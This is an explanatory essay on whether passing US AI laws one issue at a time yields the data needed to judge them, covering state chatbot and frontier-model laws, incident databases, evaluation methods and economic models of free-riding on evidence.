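# Piecemeal and coordinated AI governance: whether lawmaking one issue at a time produces the data good policy needs

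## What piecemeal and coordinated AI governance mean

Piecemeal AI governance means making separate rules for different harms from artificial intelligence, usually after each harm becomes visible and with no common plan for measuring results. For example, one statute deals with biased hiring software and another with sexual deepfakes. Most AI law in the United States is piecemeal. Coordinated AI governance means that one body, or several under common rules, collects comparable data on AI and its effects for use in rulemaking.

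Critics of piecemeal lawmaking think it leaves lawmakers guessing. A legislature can pass a chatbot law without knowing how many children chatbots harm, and five years later it may still not know whether the law helped. Both unknowns are evidence gaps, meaning facts that a policy choice depends on but nobody has measured. The critics want shared institutions to fill these gaps. Defenders reply that legislatures can pass separate laws faster, that a mistake in one does limited damage, and that lawmakers learn more from many small rules than from a single large one.

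### Breadth, level and measurement

The debate conflates three questions: how broad each rule is, which level of government makes it, and who measures its effects. Existing laws show that a broad law is not always national and that a national law does not always come with good data, contrary to what people often assume.

Take breadth first. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. These are narrow laws, and they don't touch hiring or health insurance. Yet all three provide for incident reporting, a duty to report harms or near misses to a central body, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, sets out. So a narrow rule can produce a count that covers every company under it. (Whether anybody adds the three states' counts together is another matter.)

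Colorado took the opposite approach with its 2024 AI Act, which covered "high-risk" systems across many sectors and would have required companies to run risk management programs and write impact assessments. The legislature delayed it, a court paused its enforcement, and on May 14, 2026 the governor signed a replacement that relies on notice and disclosure instead, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a survey from an advocacy group for startups. Politics and litigation ended the original law before it took effect, so no company ever had to write an assessment under it, and it is weak evidence about how well broad laws produce data once they are in force. The European Union's AI Act is a fairer case, but *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) treats the flow of evidence from developers to lawmakers as something still to be organized there. The paper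 proposes technical sandboxes, or test environments for AI systems, as the main source of that evidence.

The level of government that passes a law is also only loosely related to how many issues the law covers and whether it requires measurement. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed in 2025, applies nationwide but addresses a single harm. It requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours. Colorado's act covered dozens of uses of AI, though only in that state. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress should act and the states should not, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Congress could follow that advice and still pass a series of narrow statutes that require no measurement.

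"Patchwork" and "preemption" concern the level of government that makes the rules, and both are often confused with "piecemeal". A patchwork is a set of differing rules on the same matter in different jurisdictions, especially US states. Preemption occurs when a national law displaces state or local laws on the same matter. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology firms, objects to a patchwork of inconsistent state laws on the grounds of compliance costs and legal uncertainty. Preemption would fully resolve that complaint, but it would not by itself produce data on how often AI harms people.

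Tennessee passed two chatbot laws in its 2026 session, only one of which was designed to gather evidence. According to Engine, one law makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to, for example, simulate human conversation or provide emotional support. The other imposes no rules on companies and commissions a state study of how to regulate chatbots. The felony law is a substantive rule, which governs what a system may do or who may use it. The study law is an evidence-seeking rule, whose main purpose is to bring information to regulators, researchers or the public. Many laws on frontier models also contain process rules, which govern how a developer works, such as what it must document, test or report.

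Measuring how often AI causes harm requires a denominator, the amount of use or exposure by which the count of harms is divided, such as conversations, users or miles driven. Forty complaints about a chatbot amount to one per 10,000 users if it has 400,000 users, but one per million if it has 40 million.

A comparison group is a set of people or places not under a rule, which researchers use to estimate what would have happened without the rule. If self-harm among teenagers falls by a tenth both in a state with a chatbot law and in a neighboring state without one, the law probably did not cause the fall.

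Staggered adoption means that the same rule takes effect in different places at different times, so the late places can serve as a comparison group for the early ones. Without planning to, state lawmakers have done something close to this with companion chatbots, AI systems that keep up a continuing social or emotional relationship with their users. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found laws already in effect in New York, California and Hawaii, with nine more states to follow in 2027. The match is imperfect because the twelve laws differ in which products they cover and what they require. Researchers also can't use the staggered dates unless somebody records the same outcomes in all twelve states. But a single national law with a single start date would remove even this chance of a comparison, a drawback that industry advocates of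 uniformity rarely have reason to mention.

### AI lawmaking in late 2026

The number of state AI bills has grown quickly. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, from MultiState, a firm that tracks state lawmaking, reports fewer than 200 in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. For 2026, Engine reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states.

Far fewer bills become law. The Center on Technology Policy at New York University counted 109 AI laws in 29 states between January and July 1, 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 in all of that year. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, the center's director, Babwah Brennen (2026), suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states acting without much reducing the number of laws. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were "increasingly"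 regulating AI despite the president's warning. That was true of bills introduced, but the number of laws enacted was slightly behind the previous year's pace.

The number of state AI laws depends on which laws a count includes. For 2025, the New York University center counts 159. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) counts roughly 100, in 38 states. *The State of State AI* (2025), from the Future of Privacy Forum, counts 20, out of 210 bills in 42 states. The Forum, a think tank on data policy, leaves out bills that are unlikely to bind private companies directly, such as those on elections or public education. Its *From Proposal to Passage* (2026), which has a similar focus on private-sector developers and deployers, finds only 27 state laws, in 14 states, from 2023 to 2025. People can cite different counts to argue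 that states are smothering the industry or that they have barely started.

The trackers agree that states are moving from broad AI laws toward narrow ones. In 2024, Colorado's act looked like the model for the country. In 2025, no state passed anything similarly broad, and only 2.1% of the bills that the Future of Privacy Forum tracked fell under "comprehensive AI". Bills in its "regulatory agency" category made up 0.8%, so state lawmakers were not putting much effort into new institutions either. For 2026, Babwah Brennen describes the "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. There are exceptions, such as New York, where the Senate passed a Colorado-style bill with independent audits and sent it to the Assembly in June. But state lawmakers have mostly focused on narrow laws, especially on chatbots, with more than 100 bills and 14 enactments in the first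 half of the year.

The Future of Privacy Forum describes a shift in 2025 away from duties like impact assessments and towards transparency. Eight of the laws and regulations it tracked that year require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. In these laws, transparency mostly means a notice on a screen, which may well be useful to the person reading it but doesn't give regulators any data.

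Lawmakers also chose topics for reasons that had little to do with measured harm. Chatbots drew attention after court cases and widely reported incidents in which they allegedly encouraged young people to consider suicide. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws but named child safety and data center infrastructure among the areas the federal government should leave to the states. States then legislated heavily in both, though Babwah Brennen notes that both subjects would probably have attracted legislators anyway.

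Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI statute. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the only federal law in the Future of Privacy Forum's list for 2023 to 2025. Several drafts are in circulation, including one that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive that result, though they think a federal standard is now possible. Any bill would also have to get past a president who prefers light regulation. Londono (2026), writing from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes this in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

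Outside the United States, the widest view comes from Digital Policy Alert, an independent repository of policy changes affecting the digital economy. It monitors more than 60 jurisdictions daily and links each finding to an official government source (Buza and Taha, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). It is an excellent record of what governments have decided, but the usual international indices don't show what happened afterwards. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that all 28 indicators in the OECD's AI index measure whether countries have implemented policies or have the capacity to, and none tracks whether a policy achieved its goal. It also argues that no standard metric exists for whether an AI law reduces harm.

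### The argument in five premises

The case against piecemeal lawmaking is easier to test in pieces. Put as strictly as it will go, it runs like this:

1. Whether a rule is good depends on facts about harms and about what the rule changes.
2. Those facts must be deliberately collected.
3. Laws made one issue at a time seldom collect them.
4. The gap distorts which rules lawmakers choose next.
5. A coordinated institution would fill the gap at acceptable cost.

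This argument is a reconstruction from positions that different people hold, and a reader can accept much of it without accepting its conclusion. Someone might agree that lawmakers lack the data they need, but conclude that every narrow law should include a reporting clause and that no new institution is needed.

Good rules depend on facts to different degrees. A ban on publishing sexual deepfakes of real people rests mostly on the judgment that publishing them is wrong, and data on how common they are would not overturn it. But lawmakers need evidence to know whether a 48-hour deadline gets the images taken down.

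Others accept the same claim but draw the opposite lesson from it. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models, he said that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress, and her co-signers had written to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes both as examples of a wider demand for evidence before rules. That demand is circular, because if nobody has a duty to collect the evidence, its absence can justify inaction indefinitely. California partly addressed this problem a year later by enacting SB 53, a narrower law that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, so the state can now gather some of the facts it said it lacked.

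SB 53 is also a problem for the critics' third premise, that single-issue laws seldom collect data, because it is a single-issue law that does collect data. The shift to on-screen notices supports the premise, but the frontier laws count against it. Since the premise is about how often such laws collect data, settling it requires examining what data particular laws have produced.

The claim about distorted choices is harder to assess. If legislators pick topics by following headlines and guessing what the federal government will tolerate, better data might change little, and the lack of it would be a smaller cause of bad rules than the critics suppose.

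Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create an expert agency. They think that US technology policy, by stretching laws written for other industries and purposes, has built up a version of what programmers call technical debt, the hasty patches that make software harder to change later. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, proposes a commission that might have to report on AI's risks within 90 days of its creation. This duty to provide information would fit alongside narrow statutes as easily as broad ones.

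The opponents hold different positions. CCIA wants one national approach and "targeted, practical safeguards", so it opposes the patchwork but supports narrow rules. *AI Regulation*, from the Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, warns that waiting for comprehensive regulation carries serious risks of its own. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reject the idea that governments get only one chance to regulate AI, and want lawmakers to revise rules as evidence comes in. They largely agree with the critics on the need for evidence, but leave open whether a central body has to gather it.

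## What data would show whether an AI rule works

To judge whether an AI rule works and revise it as evidence comes in, lawmakers most need four things: a count of harms, a denominator to turn that count into a rate, a comparison group, and a check on whether the harm has moved somewhere the count doesn't cover. Researchers also need data on each step by which the rule is meant to reduce harm, because the rule can fail at any of them.

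### From a rule to its results

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, describes those steps in *Listening · Learning · Leading* (2015), a report on what makes a regulator excellent. A regulator uses its staff, money and legal powers to take actions such as writing rules, inspecting companies and responding to accidents. These actions should change how companies behave, which should in turn improve conditions in the world. Some improvements, such as cleaner air, are intermediate outcomes that lead to an ultimate outcome, such as better public health. A separate branch of his model covers perceptions, including public trust in the regulator.

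For a rule that requires chatbots to respond safely when a user mentions suicide, the chain might look like this:

| Step | What should happen | Data that would show it | Who usually holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's actions | The state tests products and investigates complaints | Budgets, inspection and enforcement records | The regulator |
| Companies' behavior | Chatbots detect users at risk and reply safely | Product tests, samples of conversations | The companies |
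| Intermediate outcome | More users at risk contact a crisis line | Call records, surveys of users | Crisis lines, researchers |
| Ultimate outcome | Fewer young people die by suicide | Death records | Health authorities |

Death records alone can't show why a rule failed. If youth suicides stay level after the rule takes effect, the state may never have enforced it, companies may have complied only on paper, or safer replies may not change what users do. Each failure calls for a different response from the legislature.

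Even perfect compliance with a rule may fail to reduce a problem if the regulator has misunderstood its causes. Coglianese gives the example of identity checks at airports, which make passengers feel protected but probably do little for safety, because would-be terrorists can easily get false identity cards. A notice telling users that they are talking to a machine could be similarly ineffective. A regulator can quickly check whether the notice is there, and parents may like it, but neither fact shows whether it reduces self-harm.

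Data on every step would still not prove that the rule caused an improvement. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has a similar framework that tracks regulation from inputs, such as a program's budget, to outcomes. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) notes that something other than the regulation may explain the outcomes measured. Coglianese reserves the word "evaluation" for studies that address causation, and thinks only these can show whether a rule works.

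Such evaluations are expensive, so Coglianese doesn't want regulators to evaluate every rule this way. The best candidates are rules whose expected benefits barely exceeded their costs, rules with very uncertain effects, and rules that rest on assumptions many other rules share. Most rules on chatbots would qualify simply because their effects are so uncertain.

### Counting harms

Public incident databases are the closest thing to a general count of AI harms. The AI Incident Database, which researchers use most, relies on volunteers and news coverage. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters between a harm and an entry in such a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognize AI as the cause, record it, and get the record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition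 of an incident.

The losses at these filters compound. If each filter let through 80% of the cases that reached it (an invented figure), the database would hold about 26% of all harms. At 85%, it would hold about 38%. A modest improvement in reporting could therefore raise the count by 44% with no increase in harms.

The filters also favor some harms over others. A shocking reply from an American chatbot will probably be recorded if it goes viral. Slower harms often won't be, which matters for laws on companion chatbots. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyzes 1,331 incidents involving children from three public repositories, and warns that dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a reportable event. Every account in its data came from someone other than the child, such as a journalist, a litigant or a platform.

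Large companies attract more coverage too. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with what companies disclosed to investors, warns that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample except Alphabet. But OpenAI has an enormous number of users, so its rank doesn't show whether its products are more dangerous than other companies'.

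Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to learn from incident records whether companies do what governance rules expect of them. They began with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and narrowed these to 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, removing scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases that didn't bear on their question. They then used automated text analysis to look for signs of company action, such as monitoring the system, reporting the failure or withdrawing the product. They checked these signs against provisions of the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and a voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

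77.1% of the incidents showed no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after a product's release. Outsiders, including journalists, users and regulators, detected 95% of the incidents.

These figures don't show that 77% of companies fail to monitor their systems, because news stories seldom describe a company's internal monitoring, and a fault that a company finds and quietly fixes doesn't become news. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The EU also adopted the AI Act only in June 2024, so a company whose product failed in 2021 can't have broken it, however the study classifies the incident.

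In their main comparison, Mumtaz and colleagues counted 87.5% of the incidents that companies detected themselves as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring provision, against 5.3% of those that outsiders detected. They conclude that internal monitoring plausibly contributes to compliance, but part of the gap follows from their definition, because their test for compliance used the way an incident came to light as one of its inputs. The comparison also included only 24 internally detected incidents.

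The study is more convincing about the public record. Of the 219 incidents to which the GDPR applied, 92.2% had too little documentation for the researchers to judge whether anyone had complied. Outsiders usually can't tell from public sources what a company did before its system failed.

### Why reports can rise when risk does not

The number of incident reports can rise for at least three reasons, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Each use of the technology may have become riskier, people may be using it more, or people may have become more likely to notice and report what goes wrong.

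Growth in use can hide the effect of a law. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million each month. A law then halves this risk while the chatbot grows from 10 million users to 40 million (all invented figures). The monthly count of harms still doubles, from 10 to 20, so the law looks like a failure.

Reporting habits also change, and not always in the same direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that as AI use grows, rising public attention brings more reports into the AI Incident Database, while incidents that have become routine stop attracting coverage. It suggests that underreporting is probably by far the larger problem. Companies' own disclosures have a different bias, because a company that spends more on detecting abuse will find more of it.

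Abraham and colleagues checked the AI Incident Database against a better count in one field, driverless cars, because California requires companies that test them to report their collisions and the miles they drive. The researchers compared monthly totals from January 2019 to February 2025, which they call 85 months, although the dates span 74. The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while California had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for late reporting, didn't produce a statistically significant correlation either.

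The researchers then sorted each month into phases adapted from epidemiology, such as "rapid expansion", once using the database and once using California's records. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. California's records also showed five shifts in the level of collisions, only two of which appeared in the database.

Some of this mismatch arises because the two sources collect different incidents. California's figures include small collisions that no newspaper would cover. The database includes Teslas driving under human supervision and a few incidents from outside the state. It might track serious injuries better than it tracks collisions overall. Still, a lawmaker who used the database to judge whether driverless cars were getting safer would have learned almost nothing about the trend in collisions.

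Incidents per million miles driven fell between December 2020 and November 2024, while the raw count stayed flat. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the number of incidents reflects growing use rather than worsening safety. That may well be right, but the fall is weak evidence for it, because a trend at least this strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time if the true rate had not changed.

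Most AI harms have no equivalent of the mileage record. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to substitute the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, where programmers share code and give stars to projects they like. They analyzed 296 incidents and, after adjusting for the stars and for Google searches about deepfakes, found a lasting rise that began in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The finding held up when they varied their statistical settings. But stars reflect programmers' interest in a tool, and nobody knows how closely that interest follows the number of deepfakes people make.

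The study also estimates the effects of particular policies. It finds that risk fell markedly after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but did not improve after broad measures such as the EU AI Act. If true, this would matter a great deal to the choice between narrow and broad rules. But the evidence is only suggestive, because the study lacks a real denominator and because the tools, the platforms and the press also changed in many ways during the same months.

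Press coverage can also make a loose count look like a firm finding. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2026 post on the AI Incident Database's blog that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud taking place on an industrial scale.

The databases are still useful. A single well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of harm exists and how it came about. Experts can learn more from the reports. Abraham and colleagues read those on driverless cars one by one and could tell when the companies Waymo and Cruise began operating in California and when Cruise stopped, but they could not work out the risk per mile from them.

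### Comparing places with and without the rule

Even with a reliable rate, researchers need a comparison group, ideally one chosen at random. A regulator that can audit only half of all chatbot companies in a year could draw lots to decide which half, then compare the two groups.

Where rules can't be assigned at random, Coglianese recommends statistical methods that approximate random assignment. "Differences-in-differences" subtracts the change in places without a rule from the change in places with one. "Regression discontinuity" compares cases just above and just below a legal threshold. If a law covered only chatbots with at least a million users, researchers could compare a chatbot with 1.02 million users to one with 980,000, since the two would probably be much alike apart from the law. Researchers can also match each company under a rule with a similar one outside it. Voluntary programs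 are hard to evaluate by any of these methods because the companies that sign up may be the ones that were already careful.

Results from different places can be compared only if the places count the same things. In 2012 the energy regulator of Alberta, Canada, commissioned a review that tried to compare the province's pipeline safety with that of other jurisdictions. The reviewers concluded that they couldn't, because each jurisdiction had its own requirements on which leaks companies must report and in how much detail. The twelve US states with companion chatbot laws could easily end up with data that can't be compared either.

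Collecting comparable data wouldn't require a single regulator. About a dozen national offshore oil and gas regulators in the International Regulators' Forum have agreed on common definitions for a short list of measures, including deaths, injuries, collisions and gas releases. Each still regulates its own country's industry.

Measurement also has to start before a rule takes effect, and governments often start too late. The OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness* reports that fewer than half of its member countries build clear benchmarks and performance indicators into rules when they design them. For some AI harms, nobody can collect the missing data later. For example, if a company has deleted last year's conversations, researchers can't find out how its chatbot replied then.

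State AI laws pose a further difficulty that pipeline rules don't. A pipeline stays in one place, but a chatbot company may find it simpler to change its product for the whole country than for one state. Users in the comparison states then get the same safer replies, so a study comparing the states finds no effect even though the law worked everywhere.

### Harm that moves elsewhere

A rule can also push harm out of the area researchers measure. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that AI regulation tends to move risk from regulated uses to unregulated ones and from visible companies to obscure ones. The regulated area then looks like a success. For example, teenagers who can no longer use a regulated companion app might switch to a small foreign one, or run a freely available model on a home computer, where no company keeps a log.

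Paz argues from the theory of complex systems and offers no data on how much harm rules displace. The amount matters because a rule that eliminates four fifths of a harm and displaces the rest is good, while one that displaces all of it achieves nothing. Figures from the regulated companies would look the same in both cases.

Displacement between states can distort a comparison even more. Suppose that users in the states with a law and users in the other states each have 1,000 harmful conversations a month (invented figures again), and that the law moves 100 of these to the other states without preventing any. The totals become 900 and 1,100. A researcher who subtracts one change from the other will wrongly conclude that the law prevented 200 harmful conversations a month.

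*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) notes that users can often get around age restrictions with a VPN, a service that can make a connection appear to come from another place. A teenager with a VPN can keep using the same chatbot without traveling, and the company may record the conversation as coming from a state without the law.

To check for displacement, researchers can add up the harm in both groups of states, watch downloads of VPNs and uncovered apps around the date a law takes effect, and ask young people about every chatbot they use. Death records include a death whichever product the person had been using, but the effect of a chatbot law is hardest to see in them.

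### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that the states with a chatbot law together have 1,000 youth suicides a year and the other states have 2,000. A researcher has data for one year before the law and one year after it, and wants to know whether deaths fell by a larger percentage in the states with the law.

Counts like these vary from year to year by chance. A count that averages 1,000 will typically be off by about 32, its square root, or 3.2%. The comparison involves four counts, each with its own random error. On a logarithmic scale, which lets the researcher subtract one percentage change from another, the standard error of the result is

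√(1/1,000 + 1/1,000 + 1/2,000 + 1/2,000) ≈ 0.055

or about 5.5%. Researchers usually plan for an effect of at least 2.8 standard errors, which gives them an 80% chance of detecting it if they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. Here that means an effect of about 15%, or some 150 deaths a year. The calculation is optimistic, since it assumes that nothing except chance and the law makes the two groups of states differ.

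Now suppose that chatbots contribute to 2% of the deaths, and that the law prevents half of those. It then saves ten lives a year, or 1% of the total. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data, so detecting an effect about 15 times smaller takes about 235 times as much data. The researcher would need about 235 years of records from before the law and another 235 from after it. With only two years of data, the study would very probably find no significant effect even though the law worked, and opponents could wrongly cite that result as evidence that it had failed.

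More detailed death records would help much more than waiting. If investigators reliably noted every death to which a chatbot had contributed, the researcher could look at those deaths alone. They would fall from 20 a year to 10 in the states with the law and stay at 40 in the others, and four years of data on each side would be enough. Reliable notes would be hard to get, because investigators would have to read the conversations and judge how much they had mattered. Investigators might also look harder in states where a new law had drawn their attention to chatbots.

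Companies' behavior is far easier to measure. Suppose reviewers grade the chatbot's replies to users at risk of suicide in 20,000 conversations from before the law and 20,000 from after it. The share of conversations with poor replies falls from 9% to 8%, or from 1,800 to 1,600. The standard error of that difference is about 0.28 percentage points, so the fall is 3.6 standard errors, and chance would very rarely produce one as large.

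But only the companies hold these conversations, so a state has to make them hand over a sample or trust their figures, and a company's figure can improve without any reply getting better. Suppose the company upgrades the software that flags users at risk and it picks up 5,000 extra conversations, mostly milder ones, with poor replies in 4% of them. Poor replies now appear in 2,000 of 25,000 conversations, or 8%, which is the same apparent improvement as before. To rule this out, reviewers have to apply the same definition of an at-risk conversation to both periods.

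The company might also have released a better model at about the same time, for reasons unrelated to the law. Samples of the same size from states without the law would distinguish the two explanations, as long as the company treats the states differently, but they would also add random error. If the share in those states stays at 9%, the one-point fall is only 2.5 standard errors, and the researcher needs about 25,000 conversations in each of the four groups to get back to 2.8.

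Even then, the study would show only that the law changed what the chatbot writes to people at risk, not that it prevented any deaths. The 200 conversations that improved may have been with people who were never going to harm themselves. The few that end in a death may stretch over months, and reviewers who grade one conversation at a time could easily misjudge them. Some users who dislike the safer replies might stop mentioning suicide or move to another product. They would then drop out of the sample while their risk stayed the same or grew. To estimate how many deaths the law prevented, researchers would need to know how much a poor reply raises a person's risk. They would have to follow people for months after such conversations, and the company's logs don't record what users do after they close the app.

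## Why separate lawmakers collect too little evidence

A study that followed people for months after they confided in a chatbot would help every state considering a chatbot law, but the state that commissioned it would pay the full cost. Economists call such knowledge a public good because one state can use it without leaving less for the others, and it is hard to keep from them once published. Buyers who act separately tend to buy too little of a public good.

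This reasoning is the main theoretical support for the critics' claim that single-issue laws seldom collect the data good policy needs. But evidence gaps have several causes, which call for different remedies. A broader law might help if each law is too narrow to justify a study. If the problem is that fifty legislatures act separately, it would affect a broad state law as much as a narrow one. Some causes would affect any law, whichever legislature passed it.

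### What a study is worth to one state

Suppose, using invented figures, that a state is considering a ban on an AI product. The ban would cost its residents 40 in lost benefits and enforcement expenses. Without the ban, the product has a 30% chance of causing harm worth 100, all of which the ban would prevent.

A legislature that knows only this should leave the product alone, because the expected loss from doing so is 0.3 × 100 = 30, less than the loss of 40 from a ban. A legislature that knew whether the product was dangerous would ban it only in the 30% of cases where it was, for an expected loss of 0.3 × 40 = 12. Knowing the answer is therefore worth 30 − 12 = 18.

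A study that settles the question is worth 18 to a single state, so no state should buy it alone if it costs 50. If ten such states face the same choice, and the same answer holds in all of them, the study is worth 180 to the group, and an even split would cost each state 5. But each state would do better still by letting the other nine pay, since it could read the results anyway.

The study isn't worthwhile for a single state, whatever the chance of harm. Knowledge is worth most when lawmakers are torn between banning and not banning. Here that happens at a 40% chance of harm, where both choices have the same expected loss, and knowledge is then worth only 24 to one state. At a 90% chance of harm it is worth 4, because the legislature would pass the ban anyway and would rarely be wrong.

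Three states could be enough, though, rather than ten. Together they would gain 54, enough to cover the cost. They could therefore collect the evidence through a small pact, without a national body, provided they agreed on what to study and who pays.

A state three times as large would buy the study on its own. A ban would cost it 120, the possible harm would be 300, and the knowledge would be worth 54. The nine smaller states would together get knowledge worth 162 for free. This may partly explain why California, the most populous state, was early to require incident reports from frontier developers. But in the example, the knowledge is worth only slightly more to the large state than the study costs, and if the study cost 55, nobody would buy it.

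A small state can also reach 54 if one round of data collection answers three questions. A sample of chatbot conversations might show how the product responds to talk of suicide, whether it encourages dependence, and whether it gives dangerous medical advice. In this case, narrow lawmaking itself causes the shortage of evidence, because three separate bills may each be too small to justify a sample that would be worth buying for all three. Only related subjects can share a sample, since chatbot conversations don't help a state judge hiring software.

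All of this assumes that a finding from one state holds in the others. Suppose instead that it matches the truth in another state only some of the time, whether the study found danger or safety:

| How often the finding holds in another state | Worth to each of the nine other states | Worth to all ten states |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | 180 |
| 80% | 8.8 | 97.2 |
| 70% | 4.2 | 55.8 |
| 60% | 0 | 18 |

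The study's value falls much faster than its accuracy. At 80% accuracy, a finding of danger raises the chance of harm in another state from 30% to 63%, so that state passes the ban. At 60%, the same finding raises the chance only to 39%. The expected harm is then 39, just below the cost of the ban, so the other state doesn't pass it, whatever the study found.

In that case a central body would need to commission ten studies instead of one, which would cost 500 and be worth 180. How well findings transfer probably depends on the question. A national chatbot gives much the same replies in Ohio as in Oregon, so a study of the product should be useful in both. A study of a law's effectiveness may transfer less well, because states enforce their laws differently.

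### Waiting for a neighbor to go first

In the example, each state turns down the study because it costs more than it is worth to that state. A state may also turn down something worth the cost, hoping a neighbor will do it first. Rose-Ackerman pioneered the formal analysis of this problem in *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980). Politicians who want to stay in office have less reason to try a new policy if their state can copy whatever succeeds elsewhere.

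*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) analyzes two districts that each decide whether to experiment with a policy. Both then see the results, and each can keep its own policy or copy its neighbor's. Suppose a trial costs 30 and has a 60% chance of producing a policy worth 100 to each district that uses it. A district on its own would expect to gain 60 − 30 = 30, so it would run the trial. If its neighbor is already running one, however, it can wait and expect to gain 60 at no cost. Running its own trial as well would raise the chance of at least one success to 84%, but the district would expect only 54 after paying for it. So it waits, even though the pair would expect a total of 108 from two trials and only 90 from one.

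States in the model also experiment with the wrong policies. Two neighboring states would learn more if each tried a policy the other could use. Instead, each picks one that suits its neighbor less, even when that makes the policy worse for itself, because a neighbor with nothing worth copying has to run its own trial. This happens most when the states are alike, so Callander and Harstad conclude that a federation does best when its members differ somewhat. Legislators seem unlikely to write chatbot laws with this in mind. Different sponsors and lobbyists are a simpler explanation for why the twelve companion chatbot laws vary.

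In the model, a national government can improve matters by later imposing one state's policy on everyone. States compete to have their policy chosen, which Callander and Harstad call a "policy tournament". This competition can lead them to experiment more and to try policies that suit their neighbors better, but some states end up with a law they like less. For AI, such a tournament would encourage useful experiments only if Congress chose the winning policy by its results. A law that simply preempted state rules for three years would give states nothing to compete for.

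*Laboratories of Democracy*, a paper in an economics journal, is more favorable to separate lawmaking because it assumes that politicians care about their careers. It finds that local politicians try more varied policies than national ones if the public can't see policymaking clearly and a great reputation is worth disproportionately more than a good one. A governor who hopes to become president might then gamble on an unusual law. But even in this model, separate governments learn more than a central one only if the districts are similar enough, presumably because one district's lessons would otherwise be of little use to the others.

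American states are passing many AI laws, which doesn't fit the free-riding theory's prediction of too few new policies. One explanation, from the legal scholars Tyler and Gerken, is that networks of interest groups, activists and funders do most of the work needed to enact new state policies. A state legislature doesn't have to develop a law itself if an advocacy group provides one.

Those groups have much less reason to pay for measurement. An organization that has campaigned for a chatbot law gains little from a study that might find the law useless. Callander and Harstad's model also leaves this problem out, because a district in the model learns whether its policy succeeded just by trying it. With AI laws, finding out whether a policy succeeded is usually the expensive part. Free riding is therefore likely to produce many laws and few evaluations.

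This kind of waiting comes from having many jurisdictions, not from narrow rules. Fifty states that each passed a broad AI act would have just as much reason to leave evaluation to the others. A single national legislature has fewer places to copy from, although it can still wait for other countries.

### Why a national body might not do the research either

In the worked example, a national government would gain 180 from a study that costs 50. Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, gives a reason to doubt that it would buy the study. Governments act through officials, and an official who researches a decision puts in most of the time and effort but receives only a small part of the benefit. In an example Stephenson borrows from the economist Gordon Tullock, a judge can decide a difficult case quickly with little thought, but reaching the correct answer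 may take weeks, and the public gets most of the benefit of that extra work.

Even dedicated officials have too little incentive to collect evidence, because the satisfaction they get from a slightly better national AI law is much smaller than the country's gain from it. Voters can't easily correct this with rewards or punishments, because they seldom see how much research went into a law and may not know for years whether it worked. Larger budgets help, but Stephenson expects officials to spend part of the money on work they find more rewarding.

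This problem affects lawmaking in general. A broad federal AI act would have it too. So would the staff of a new AI agency, unless their careers depended on measurement.

Adding agencies doesn't always produce better information. If several agencies can answer the same question, each may do less because it expects the others to do enough. Extra agencies often help on balance, but Stephenson notes that when each must commit substantial resources before it learns anything useful, adding more can make the overall information worse.

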